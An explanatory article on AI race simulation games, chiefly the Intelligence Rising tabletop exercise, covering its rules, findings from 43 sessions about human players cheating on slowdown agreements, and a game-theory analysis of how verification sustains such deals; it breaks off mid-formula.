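# Simulation games of the AI race: what wargames and role-play show about trust, deception and agreements to slow AI progress

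## What is an AI race game, and how is one played?

An AI race game is a simulation in which people play the governments and companies that compete to build very powerful artificial intelligence. The players usually work in small teams for an afternoon, while a facilitator leads them through about a decade of an imagined future. They hire researchers, pass laws, spy on each other and sign treaties. By the end, one or more teams may have built a system that could remake society, and the players then learn whether it was safe.

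Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began to play such games in 2017, and think tanks and security researchers have since built others. The games appeal partly because people can negotiate a deal to slow the development of advanced AI, keep it or cheat on it, and discuss their reasons afterwards. If the United States, China and the leading AI companies made such a deal in reality, nobody could know beforehand whether it would hold, and a failure might do great harm. How much we can learn from players' behaviour about real governments and companies depends a good deal on how the games work.

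Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises and role-play

AI race games descend from wargames. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) traces the method to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, where officers used it to teach strategy without casualties. Two teams competed on a board that represented territory. Later games covered diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, which have no front line, and businesses adopted the method to rehearse their moves against competitors. A wargame today therefore need not involve a war, but it must have players whose decisions affect each other. RAND, the American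 research institute that has run such games for decades, adds the condition that the results have no direct effect on the real world.

In a role-play, each participant takes the part of someone in the situation, such as a president or the head of a company, and tries to act as that person would. Participants respond to rivals who have their own plans, whereas an expert asked to predict what the president would do has to imagine every side of the conflict alone.

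Avin and colleagues collected from earlier writers the conditions under which role-play is worth the effort. Several parties in conflict make decisions that depend on one another, their options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Large changes should also be likely, because a forecaster can predict small ones by extrapolating from the past. A race to build powerful AI fits these conditions rather well. Avin and colleagues also cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in a conflict badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Those forecasts could be checked against known outcomes, which is not yet possible for a race to the most advanced AI.

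Wargames also differ in size. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why. Their answers usually don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises, such as Intelligence Rising, fall between the two. They are facilitated games of a few hours in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario.

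As the scenario unfolds, somebody has to decide what the players' actions achieve. Wargamers call this adjudication, and in a tabletop exercise it usually falls to the facilitator, who runs the game. No rulebook can list every move in advance. If a player announces that the United States will take over its largest AI company, for example, the facilitator has to decide whether Congress would go along and whether the company would sue. The ruling may come from judgement, a fixed procedure, a throw of dice or some mixture of these. For this particular move, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising require extra checks to model either opposition in Congress or the company's legal challenge. Some other games use a matrix that weighs the resources behind each action. Large games may appoint a "white cell", a group whose only job is to adjudicate, partly so that the players do not suspect the facilitator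 of steering the game. In most sessions of Intelligence Rising, a single facilitator ran the game and did all the adjudication.

### Games that teach and games that test

Two games with the same teams and dice can serve different purposes. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, has sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

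The first is system exploration, which designers use to draw out how experts think a problem works and might develop, such as what a Chinese government might do on learning that an American company was close to a breakthrough. In an alternative conditions game, designers vary the circumstances and compare the players' decisions, for example by running the same crisis with and without a hotline between the two capitals. Innovation games are for finding options that nobody has proposed yet. In an evaluation game, designers judge the players' actions against a standard set beforehand, such as whether a team followed its own safety policy under pressure.

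All of these produce information for people who did not play. A game built to teach is meant to inform the players themselves, so its designers can do things that would ruin a study, such as exaggerating, speeding up the clock, or steering a dull session towards the interesting part. Writers for Lawfare, an outlet on national security law, similarly distinguish teaching from exploration and analysis as uses of wargames.

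In an article on military education for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Bartels warns that open-ended role-play may teach the wrong lesson and make it stick, because the play is vivid, players bring their own beliefs, and the instructor cannot follow every conversation. She recommends a session afterwards to correct such errors. Her main example of games that produced lasting ideas is the series at the United States Naval War College between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. Those ideas came from running many games with changes to the scenario, roles and rules, and from a permanent staff who compared the runs over years, though each run would have seemed like an ordinary class to the students in it.

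Testing a claim about AI treaties would also take many games. To find out whether inspections make a treaty last longer, for example, researchers would give some groups a treaty with inspections and others the same scenario without inspections, keep everything else as constant as they could, and run enough groups for the luck of the dice to average out.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, describe Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise designed primarily for teaching, which is also useful for exploring plausible futures because players may attempt almost anything. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They set technical progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking real progress might be faster than they had expected. The record of the 43 games is therefore more like a teacher's notes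 on classes than the results of an experiment.

### From a three-person role-play to a structured game

The first exercise took place in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web account of the game of that name, a visit to the Oxford institute and a three-person role-play there, "which did not end well", inspired Avin to develop the idea. He had also been surveying methods for studying the future of AI. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) writes that the survey's conclusion about the value of scenario role-plays led directly to Intelligence Rising.

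For two years the game had almost no fixed rules. Avin and his collaborators ran more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, from heads of state and weapons makers to advocacy groups and the United Nations. A session had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn the players negotiated and chose private and public actions, and then the facilitator told them how the world had changed. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being timid. Their rule of thumb was that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10% chance of doing.

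In one of these sessions, in Cambridge, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept the population fairly content, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Newspaper sources in the game reported that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

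In a debrief after each game, the facilitator revealed whatever had been secret, and the players said what had surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues treat the debrief as a check on the facilitator's biases, which mattered a great deal because nearly every result depended on one person's view of the world.

The freedom also made sessions so different that the designers found it hard to see patterns across them. In late summer 2019 they met for five days at the Oxford institute and built the first structured version, with a fixed set of organisations and a system for AI research. Eight players played the American and Chinese presidents, the two countries' defence chiefs, and the chief executives and laboratory heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. A score called "world chaos" tracked the general damage.

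After a second workshop in February 2020, the game moved online because of the pandemic. The online version introduced formal conditions for winning and losing, and a simpler research system. Players used this version in all 43 games of the study, including those held in person from 2022 onwards. The designers prefer to run the game in person. Gruetzemacher told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI*, a 2025 press account of the game, that people in online sessions tend to lose interest or answer their emails. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of measures for governing AI, and the study excludes the games that used it.

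### What happens in a turn

Most sessions have eight to twelve participants, split into four teams that play the United States, China, an American company (typically Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese company (typically Tencent or Baidu). Each turn represents two years and lasts about half an hour. According to the designers' briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a game has four to six turns. With the introduction and debrief, a session takes about four hours.

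Every team has four scores. Soft power is influence and persuasion, which a team spends to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get a law passed. Hard power is military force. Teams use cyber power to break into other teams' systems and defend their own. The fourth score is an abstract budget. The whole world also has a score, global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when teams attack each other or when nobody deals with the harm that new AI products cause.

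A turn begins with negotiation. Teams talk openly or privately, trade favours, and draft agreements if they wish. The rules don't require them to be honest.

Each team then writes down two policy actions, which can be anything from a visa programme to a naval blockade. The limit of two is deliberate, since it makes attention scarce, as it is for a real government. It also means that a government that sets up inspections to check on others uses half of its policy actions for two years.

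Next, each team assigns its researchers, counted in units of "AI talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances depend on which. The tree has two lanes, one for systems that handle language and model the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In each lane, progress on one level unlocks the next. For example, a team that develops the first-level card "General Language Model" gains a unit of talent, which it can use for further research. It can then build a text-completion product, which adds to its budget, or a capability called "Automated Propaganda", which adds to its soft power. Some of what teams build also raises "concerns", the game's term for harmful side effects, which they can try to reduce with later actions.

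The most advanced AI in the game, on the fourth and top level of the tree, is radically transformative AI, which has effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. Its two forms are AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, and comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of more specialised systems. The tree also includes safety technologies, and researchers working on those cannot work on anything else.

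According to the briefing slides, a team must assign all of its researchers to some task every turn. So in practice, an agreement to slow, meaning any deal to pause, delay or jointly pace the development of advanced AI, is a promise about what the researchers will work on.

Teams may keep a move secret, and this rule does more than any other to make deception possible. A team reveals a secret action only to the facilitator, who resolves it in private. Each team must make at least one of its two policy actions public, but it can hide its research allocation.

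Once all the teams have committed themselves, the facilitator resolves everything at once. No team can wait to see what the others do, and a government that has used both its actions cannot respond to a surprise until the next turn. Many results depend on six-sided dice, where a 5 or a 6 is a success, so a single die succeeds one time in three. In the first structured version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability

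1 − (2/3)ⁿ,

which gives 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. Extra researchers help, though each one adds less than the one before. Finally the facilitator narrates the new state of the world, including perhaps a discovery by some company that no team is playing, and the next turn begins.

The United States holds an election every second turn, which is every four years of game time. The facilitator rolls for the result, taking into account circumstances such as unrest over unemployment, the state of the economy or foreign interference. The same people still play the American government, but they may have to play a president from the other party, with different views on the treaty they signed an hour earlier.

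A team wins if it gets one of its four scores at least three points above the next highest and keeps it there for a full turn, which gives the others one chance to respond. It also wins if it develops a transformative system safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops such a system without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no victory that all the teams share.

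The most important rule for agreements is the optional defection check. Once players have signed an AI treaty, the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to break the agreement. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties have put into verification, meaning independent ways to check that other parties keep their word. The check makes every signatory decide whether to cheat, including those who would not otherwise have considered it.

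### A worked example: signing a limit and ignoring it

The following turn and its odds are invented. It is the fourth turn of a game, and global stability has dropped to 5. The American company has six units of talent and the Chinese company has four. Both are one step away from the research that leads to transformative AI.

During the negotiation, the American government proposes that nobody start on this research until the safety technologies on the tree are complete. The Chinese government accepts on condition that both companies sign, and they do. Someone on the Chinese team asks who will check that everyone complies. Setting up an inspection body would use up one of each government's two actions. The Americans have an election coming and the Chinese want to build chip factories, so they put it off until the next turn. They have signed an unverified agreement, which rests only on the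 parties' word.

The American company now fills in its sheet. Its public action is to donate to a joint safety institute, and its secret action is to rent computing capacity abroad through a subsidiary. It openly assigns two units of talent to safety and secretly assigns the other four to the research it has just promised not to do.

When the facilitator runs the defection check, three teams answer that they comply and the American company answers that it defects. Since there are no inspectors, the facilitator rules that hiding the work requires one success on two dice, a chance of about 56%. With inspectors, she would have required both dice to succeed, a chance of 11%. The research itself gets four dice, which give it an 80% chance of success. The company therefore has a 45% chance of making the breakthrough unnoticed. Inspections would have cut that to 9%.

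If both rolls succeed, the facilitator announces to the room that the great powers have signed a historic treaty, that safety research is advancing, and that global stability has risen to 6. She then sends the American company a private message saying that it has made the breakthrough.

The other three teams have heard the same news they would have heard if everyone had kept the agreement. The Chinese company kept it and has fallen behind without knowing. Its government could use an action next turn for a cyber operation against the American company, but the news gives it no reason to. If the American company had been honest, it could not have proved it.

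Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a very similar move from actual games. In their example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing them.

### The last roll, and why several deployers are worse than one

The endgame is the last turns, when one or more teams are about to deploy transformative AI. A team that deploys has to pass a safety check, usually decided by a dice roll. The team can improve its chances of passing by working on the safety technologies, though facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

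If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone. The risk therefore depends on how many teams deploy as well as how careful each one is. If *n* teams deploy, each system is safe with probability *p*, and the rolls are independent, then all the systems are safe with probability *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.80, the chance of a good ending is 0.80 with one deployer, 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with two, and 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51 with three.

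The table gives the same calculation for safer systems. All the figures are an illustration and not the game's own odds.

| Teams that deploy | Each system safe with probability 0.80 | Each system safe with probability 0.90 | Each system safe with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

For three deployers to be as safe together as one deployer at 0.80, each of their systems would have to be safe with a probability of about 0.93. If one team's system is safe with probability 0.95 and another's with probability 0.60, the chance that both are safe is 0.57, slightly lower than for the careless team alone. Extra work by the careful team cannot raise that chance above 0.60.

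This result depends on the rolls being independent. Separate dice make them independent in the game, but real systems might share methods and flaws. If the systems were so alike that either all of them were safe or none were, the chance that all were safe would stay at 0.80 however many teams deployed. If they were only partly alike, the chance for three deployers would be between 0.51 and 0.80.

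An agreement to slow can improve these odds by reducing the number of teams that deploy or by giving them time to finish the safety technologies first. But according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitator typically still rolls a die at the end of a game in which the parties have agreed to wait for safe AI and nobody has managed to cheat. A team that is about to deploy can also hold its system back, and in almost all games the facilitator explicitly says so.

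## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

Under these rules, players mostly raced. They seldom agreed to slow the development of advanced AI, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base these findings on almost 200 hours of play, but much of the evidence comes from memory, so its reliability depends on how they collected it.

### How the facilitators collected their findings

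Three of the game's designers ran the 43 games between them. Shahar Avin, who has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, facilitated 20. James Fox, a computer scientist who trained at Oxford, facilitated 19, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who wrote his dissertation on forecasting transformative AI, facilitated 15. The numbers add up to more than 43 because ten games had two or three facilitators.

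After each game, the facilitator was meant to fill in a form about who had played, how the rules had changed, and what had happened in the early, middle, late and final stages. The facilitator was also meant to rank how strongly eleven themes had featured, such as agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. The three men did this for 17 of the 43 games, or 40%. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator wrote the client a report with similar information. At least 15 or so games had neither a form nor a report.

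The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from the games that facilitator had run, as a reminder, and led a discussion in which they settled on three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur in the game, and how running it had changed their own views. Each facilitator then wrote down his answers alone. In a last session on an online whiteboard, the three facilitators sorted everybody's notes into clusters, named the clusters and added further observations. This produced twelve clusters of recurring features, and most of the findings on trust come from these.

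Writing the answers separately made it less likely that one man's memory would shape another's, although the three had already been comparing notes on their games for years. The procedure shows what experienced facilitators remember as typical, but it doesn't measure how often something happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore use words such as "most", "often", "quite a few" and "few", and they publish no tallies of the eleven themes, even for the 17 games with forms. Only two of the findings below come with even a rough number, a count of zero for teams that delayed deployment and an approximate fraction for games in which China moved against Taiwan to get computer chips.

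### Who played

Five of the games, each with 20 to 60 players, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often take a strong interest in AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups. Seven were for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, seven for university courses, six for other training courses, six for student groups, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for other kinds of groups.

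Most groups knew more about AI than the general public does. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players worked in the field or were training to. So players who neglected safety usually knew the risks.

Twenty-one of the games were for groups in the United Kingdom and seven for groups in the United States. Six were in continental Europe, one was in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. None of the locations was in China, and players came mainly from Europe and the United States. Many felt much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, so the facilitators' reports about "China" mostly reflect how Westerners imagine its government.

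### Saying one thing and doing another

In most games, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, most teams used underhanded tactics in their secret actions while publicly pretending to play fair and denouncing other teams for unethical behaviour. The facilitators think this is to be expected in an implicitly zero-sum game, where one team's gain is another's loss. Audits of the AI companies might have exposed some of the deception, but players rarely prioritised them.

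Companies were especially inconsistent about safety. They spent "a decent amount of time" persuading governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important, mostly during the negotiation at the start of a turn. Sometimes they acted on this by assigning researchers to safety projects or founding a joint safety organisation with a government. But companies that were trying to reach transformative AI in the endgame either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to invest in it. They put most of their researchers into basic research that would unlock the next level of the technology tree, then hurriedly moved them to whatever safety technologies were still missing as they prepared to deploy. The facilitators say companies cut corners like this "frequently", but don't give a count.

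They also call it hypocritical, given how much the same companies had talked about safety. But the talk may have been sincere. 

A company falls behind if it is the only one to put its researchers on safety, so it may refuse to do so alone even if it sincerely wants everyone to be careful. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suspect that some of these teams acted out of personal conviction and others cynically sought soft power.

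Companies also raced each other, and "almost always" did so when all research was public. They poached each other's researchers and favoured projects that would let them do more research.

### Blocs, theft and attacks

Teams usually divided along national lines. The Chinese government and the Chinese company in effect acted as one team. Their players spent most turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government spent the early turns trying to win over its companies, and it often had to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. In "quite a few" games they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, and they often did the research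 in secret because such weapons were controversial.

Towards the end of a game, governments often tried to take over their companies or form partnerships with them. China usually found this easier, partly because the facilitators made American takeovers pass extra checks. In the American partnerships, the company often kept the final decision about whether to deploy. In most games the two states competed through companies they funded or supported, and in "a large minority" they competed directly.

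Theft of AI research was one of the most common events across the games. Teams stole algorithms and model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run it. Such theft was common among both governments and companies, but governments did it more. Teams also used older methods, as when the Chinese government bribed Chinese citizens at Western AI companies to pass on secret research.

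Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could steal what the other had built, sometimes even when the victim's government and company had pooled their defences. Victims often learned only near the end that they had lost their advantage. A promise to stop research is therefore less reassuring, because a team can keep it and still steal another team's results.

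States could also build up cyber power in secret, but had to build up their armies in public. The facilitators found the military build-up less destabilising, and suggest this may be because it was visible. Players also seemed to see a cyber attack as a smaller breach of international norms than a military one.

In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. Some tried to halt or steal the project with cyber operations. Others used military force, and in "a few games" players used nuclear weapons. Players who were behind feared that a rival with transformative AI would dominate them permanently, and without a treaty to protect their autonomy, they felt justified in striking first.

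The facilitators "frequently" saw a leader's strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict rather than let its adversary's values prevail. Carelessness could also provoke an attack, especially when two American companies were racing each other and China thought they were neglecting safety. Military conflict never improved the endgame. It reduced the number of data centres and researchers, destroyed safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly. After four years of these games, the facilitators were much more worried that an AI race could lead to war between states.

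Chips also caused fighting. In around a third of the most recent games, China's need for computing power was the main reason for its actions towards Taiwan, and it invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. The loss of chips set Western companies back significantly, slowed AI progress without stopping it, and increased mistrust.

### Agreements to slow and the people who broke them

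Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow the development of transformative AI or to develop it jointly. Defection was common in those games, and at least one team with significant resources for AI research usually defected. They do not say how many agreements there were or how many teams broke them.

Even if at least one team usually defects, most teams may still be keeping their word. Suppose that four teams sign an agreement and each decides independently whether to cheat. If each team complies with probability 0.84, the chance that all four comply is

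0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50.

So each team would need to cheat only about one time in six for half of all such agreements to have at least one defector. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the actual rates of cheating. The defection check may have raised those rates by making every signatory consider cheating. But a single defector with many researchers can do a great deal of damage, and according to the facilitators it usually did.

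Many talks also started late. When players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often led to negotiations in the endgame. Under time pressure, the teams usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Even when they hurriedly drafted an agreement, teams often defected, and cyber attacks or military conflict broke out in the game's closing minutes.

In earlier turns, governments were usually busy with problems that AI products had already caused. Some players were still working on misinformation or data governance while companies were pursuing transformative AI. Global stability nearly always fell as a result, in one example from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early in the game but then turned to other goals.

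American elections could undo the trust players had built. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was "usually very disruptive" to agreements, and games with such a change tended to end badly for the world. In the next turn, the American team often abandoned its earlier strategy, so other states could no longer rely on the agreements it had signed. Before an election, the team sometimes used its actions only to improve its party's chances. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

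The damage depended heavily on how players portrayed the new president. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so exaggerated acting may account for some of the damage. China had no such elections in the game. The facilitators describe its team as typically more responsible and predictable than the American one, and as willing to assign researchers to safety. Since the players were mostly Western, this is weak evidence about the real Chinese government.

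### Nobody held back at the end

No team in the 43 games delayed the deployment of transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the choice to delay. Many of these players knew the arguments for caution well, and some had made them earlier in the game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many teams reached this decision. Some games ended sooner, for example because one team had gained a decisive lead in cyber power. The finding also concerns only the moment of deployment, and some players did agree to pause at an earlier stage.

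Teams had a strong reason not to wait, because several often reached transformative AI on the final turn and a rival might deploy first. If two teams are ready and each system is safe with probability 0.80, the chance of a good ending is 0.64 if both deploy and 0.80 if one waits, but the team that waits gives its rival the victory. A team that understood these odds and deployed anyway would be accepting a greater risk to everyone in order not to lose.

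Avin and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in the first structured version of the game, where players in almost all games pursued ever more advanced technology with all the resources available to them, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. The rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* encourage this a little, because no team may leave its researchers idle, but a team could always assign them to safety.

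### The Singapore Agreement

In March 2021, participants in an online game published their recollections of it, along with a summary by Gruetzemacher, who had facilitated the game. Its date and format match a training course session that the study lists for 27 February 2021, so it was almost certainly one of the 43 games. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher called it the most interesting and entertaining game he had run since the move online, so it was probably not typical.

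The person playing China had played before and made large secret investments from the first turn. China rolled badly for two rounds, but the investments brought recurring benefits, and it eventually had far more cyber power than anyone else. In public, China complained that rapid progress in AI threatened its own security and the world's. It asked the United States and Alphabet to share their technology, and warned that it would otherwise have to concentrate on catching up.

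The American team wanted to cooperate from the beginning. It first proposed only that everyone publish their safety research. Over six years of game time, this grew into the Singapore Agreement, which the players named after the voice channel where they had negotiated much of it. The United States would police research on AI capabilities at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and all safety research would be public. Nobody was assigned to check that the governments did their part, and Gruetzemacher later listed the lack of an arbiter among the weaknesses of the early agreement.

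The agreement nearly failed over Taiwan. China had been posturing in the South China Sea, each side sank one of the other's ships, and the AI talks stopped for that round. Both sides then backed down because the agreement could not go ahead without peace.

Companies that no team was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, had not signed the agreement. The American player had expected it to freeze progress on AI, and was surprised when the facilitator explained that these companies would continue. Alphabet and Tencent together spent soft power to persuade them to stop, but some of the companies carried on.

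China also gained from a line that its player left out of the agreement. At a hurried moment, the American player asked for an amended text, and China's player posted one without the first draft's promise that China would sign a ban on hacking and give up a point of cyber power. The American player signed without noticing. If the line had stayed in, other countries could have accused China of breaking its word when it kept building up its cyber forces. China's player later presented the omission as an example of sneaky play, but did not claim to have predicted this benefit.

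Soon China was close to winning the game through its lead in cyber power. The American player suggested that Alphabet breach the agreement in a limited way, by researching autonomous cyber weapons to keep China from winning, and said the American government would ignore the breach. Alphabet went much further and researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. Its player worried that a company outside the agreement would build AGI first. He thought that if anyone was going to build it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most researchers and had done the most safety work.

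He would have preferred to do this in secret but had not understood how secret actions worked, so everyone found out at once. The American team had already used both of its actions for the turn. Its player had about two minutes to react, and only later thought of announcing that the army would take over the company.

China responded with cyber attacks and a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters in California. China's player later said the attack was meant both to stop a dangerous project and to weaken the United States. America's partners found the attack hard to condemn because Alphabet had broken the agreement first. The attack left Alphabet with a single unit of talent, and the company's roll for AGI failed.

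Meanwhile, the scandal had helped a Republican win the presidency. The American team offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but the facilitator gave the proposal little chance of passing Congress, and it failed on a dice roll. The new president then launched nuclear strikes on Chinese technology companies and cyber forces. China's cyber network was already too widely distributed for the strikes to destroy, and China gained a decisive advantage.

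China then chose to build comprehensive AI services, and spent years validating its safety procedures before fully deploying them. The final roll succeeded, and China used the system to secure communist rule over the world. Those years of validation seem to conflict with the finding that no team ever delayed deployment over safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues may not count this as a delay, since China no longer had a serious rival and had planned the wait in advance rather than stopping because of an imminent danger. The facilitators may also not have remembered it when compiling the findings.

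The American player found it unnerving how easily a slim chance of winning had overcome the wish to cooperate, and regretted not having treated another team's victory as much better than everyone's defeat. The player wrote that the early desire to cooperate had come only from liking the idea, because the rules offered no incentive for it, and asked for a version of the game that all the teams could win together.

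## Why would an agreement without verification break down?

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They would restate the American player's complaint about the Singapore game using payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome. After two sides sign an agreement to slow AI progress, each chooses in private whether to comply or cheat, so there are four possible outcomes.

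| Payoff | What happens | The prize outweighs the danger | The danger outweighs the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | You cheat and the other side complies | 10 | 7 |
| *C* | Both sides comply | 7 | 8 |
| *P* | Both sides cheat, so both race | 3 | 3 |
| *S* | You comply and the other side cheats | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. In the first set, a cheater who gets ahead does better than anyone else. In the second, a cheater still gets ahead, but by rushing may build an unsafe system that harms everyone, including the cheater, so *T* falls below *C*.

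### When cheating always pays

If nobody can ever detect cheating, the first set of numbers gives a player 10 for cheating and 7 for complying when the rival complies. When the rival cheats, the player gets 3 for cheating and 0 for complying. Cheating is therefore better whatever the rival does.

To see this for any level of trust, let *r* be the probability, in the player's own estimate, that the rival complies. Then

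complying is worth *rC* + (1 − *r*)*S*,

cheating is worth *rT* + (1 − *r*)*P*,

and cheating is better by *r*(*T* − *C*) + (1 − *r*)(*P* − *S*).

If *T* exceeds *C* and *P* exceeds *S*, this difference is positive for every value of *r*. With the numbers in the table, it is always 3. More trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the rival will comply has just as much reason to cheat as one who expects the rival to cheat. Both sides reason this way and end up with 3 each, although they could have had 7 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

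Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough to stop it from gaining anything, and that both sides then go back to racing. A player who cheats on a complying rival gets *T* with probability 1 − *q* and *P* with probability *q*. Complying is at least as good when

*C* ≥ (1 − *q*)*T* + *qP*.

Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *q*(*T* − *P*) ≥ *T* − *C*, and therefore

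*q* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*) = (10 − 7)/(10 − 3) ≈ 0.43.

So inspectors who miss more than half of all cheating could still make it worthwhile to comply with a rival who complies. The share they must catch depends on how bad a return to the race would be for the cheating country. If racing were worth 6 instead of 3, inspectors would have to catch three cheats in four. A country that expects to win an open race is therefore harder to deter than one that expects to lose it.

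Even above the threshold, a player needs some trust in the rival. If *q* is 0.5, cheating on a complier is worth 6.5 on average, and complying while the rival cheats is worth 1.5, because half of the time the victim learns of the cheating and joins the race. Complying is then the better choice only for a player who is at least 75% sure that the rival will comply. In the invented turn of Intelligence Rising, the American company had a 56% chance of hiding its research without inspectors and an 11% chance with them, so *q* was 0.44 or 0.89. With these payoffs, each side would have to be 94% sure of the other's compliance if there were no inspectors, but only 9% sure if there were.

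### When the danger is shared

With the second set of numbers, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides. A player who is certain that the rival complies will comply too, since 8 is more than 7. A player who is certain that the rival cheats will cheat, since 3 is more than 0. Between these extremes the choice depends on trust. Without detection,

complying is worth 8*r* + 0(1 − *r*) = 8*r*,

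and cheating is worth 7*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 + 4*r*.

Complying is at least as good as racing when 8*r* ≥ 3 + 4*r*, so *r* must be at least 0.75. Two governments that both want restraint will therefore race if each is only 70% sure the other will comply.

Suppose next that inspectors catch each side's cheating half of the time, and that the agreement then lapses into racing. Cheating on a complier becomes worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5. Complying with a cheat becomes worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now

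complying is worth 8*r* + 1.5(1 − *r*) = 1.5 + 6.5*r*,

and cheating is worth 5*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 + 2*r*.

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 4.5*r* ≥ 1.5, so inspections lower the necessary trust from 75% to one third. They make cheating less attractive, which alone would lower it to 50%. They also reveal cheating before the honest side falls too far behind, which alone would lower it from 75% to 60%.

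In general, a player who would rather comply with a complier needs trust of at least

(*P* − *S*)/((*C* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)),

where *T* and *S* are the averages after allowing for detection. The next table applies this to both sets of numbers.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Trust needed if the prize outweighs the danger | Trust needed if the danger outweighs the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough | 75% |
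| 0.25 | No amount is enough | 53% |
| 0.43 | 100% | 39% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 6% |

These figures apply only if inspectors never accuse an honest party of cheating. If false alarms ended one in ten agreements that both sides were keeping, *C* in the first set would drop from 7 to 6.6, and the threshold for *q* would rise from 0.43 to 0.49.

### Which kind of race is it?

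*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by three RAND researchers, uses a model to find the boundary between the two cases. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

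A country that accelerates alone improves its expected winnings by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

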